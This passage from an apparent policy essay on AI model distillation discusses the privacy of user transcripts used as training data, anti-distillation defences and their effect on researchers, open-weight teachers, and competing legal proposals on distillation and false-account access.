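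In such a case, the users have a stronger complaint than Anthropic, since they lost control of private information and received nothing for it. Some people sell their own transcripts, for instance through a browser extension, and Variant treats this as authorised access. But even these transcripts may contain private details about a relative, client or colleague who never agreed to share them.

Training on the transcripts could spread those details further. *From Teacher to Student* (2025) found that distillation reduces how much text a model memorises word for word, but does not guarantee privacy. The paper studies the teacher's training data, so it gives little reassurance to people whose own conversations are the training text. A developer can choose to remove names and addresses before training, but this is not automatic.

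Providers have their own interest in this information. OpenAI's terms, in the version that Henderson and Lemley reproduce, allow it to use customers' content to improve its services. Defending against distillation also requires a provider to examine traffic that may be confidential. However, the provider's customers accepted its terms and can at least read them.

### Research, open models and rules about access

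Universities and small developers often train on stronger models' outputs because they cannot pay people to write thousands of examples. Henderson and Lemley argue that broad terms of use discourage good-faith research and restrict competition. A researcher who publishes a dataset of a model's answers depends on the provider continuing to tolerate it.

Technical defences can also affect researchers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method that leaves the answers to any single account unchanged, but makes answers less varied for someone who sends similar questions from many accounts. A large academic evaluation may do this, so the paper recommends separate, approved access for researchers.

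Open-weight teachers are a legal alternative, and many of the best are Chinese. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open models. Severe sanctions might therefore take away teachers that researchers have permission to use, while doing little about false accounts.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalize intentional distillation that violates a provider's terms. Read literally, this proposal would cover a student who fine-tunes a small model on Claude's answers for a thesis and publishes it, if the provider's terms forbid such training. The proposal would also let companies decide what is criminal by rewriting their terms.

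Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, proposes regulating illegitimate access but not distillation itself. Under this proposal, the government would help developers detect false accounts, protect them from antitrust claims when they share information about such accounts, and bring computer-access cases where the facts support them. It would not create a new property right in model outputs. Henderson and Lemley likewise want legislators, rather than companies through their terms, to decide which uses of AI are harmful enough to forbid.

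This approach relies on the claims that are already strongest in court, and it would treat an American company that uses false accounts the same way as a Chinese one. Providers could still close an honest customer's account for breaking the ban on training. The approach's weak point is the trade in transcripts, because a developer could let a reseller run the false accounts, buy the results and deny any part in the deception. Legislators could close much of that gap by making buyers liable if they know, or deliberately avoid finding out, how the seller got the transcripts.
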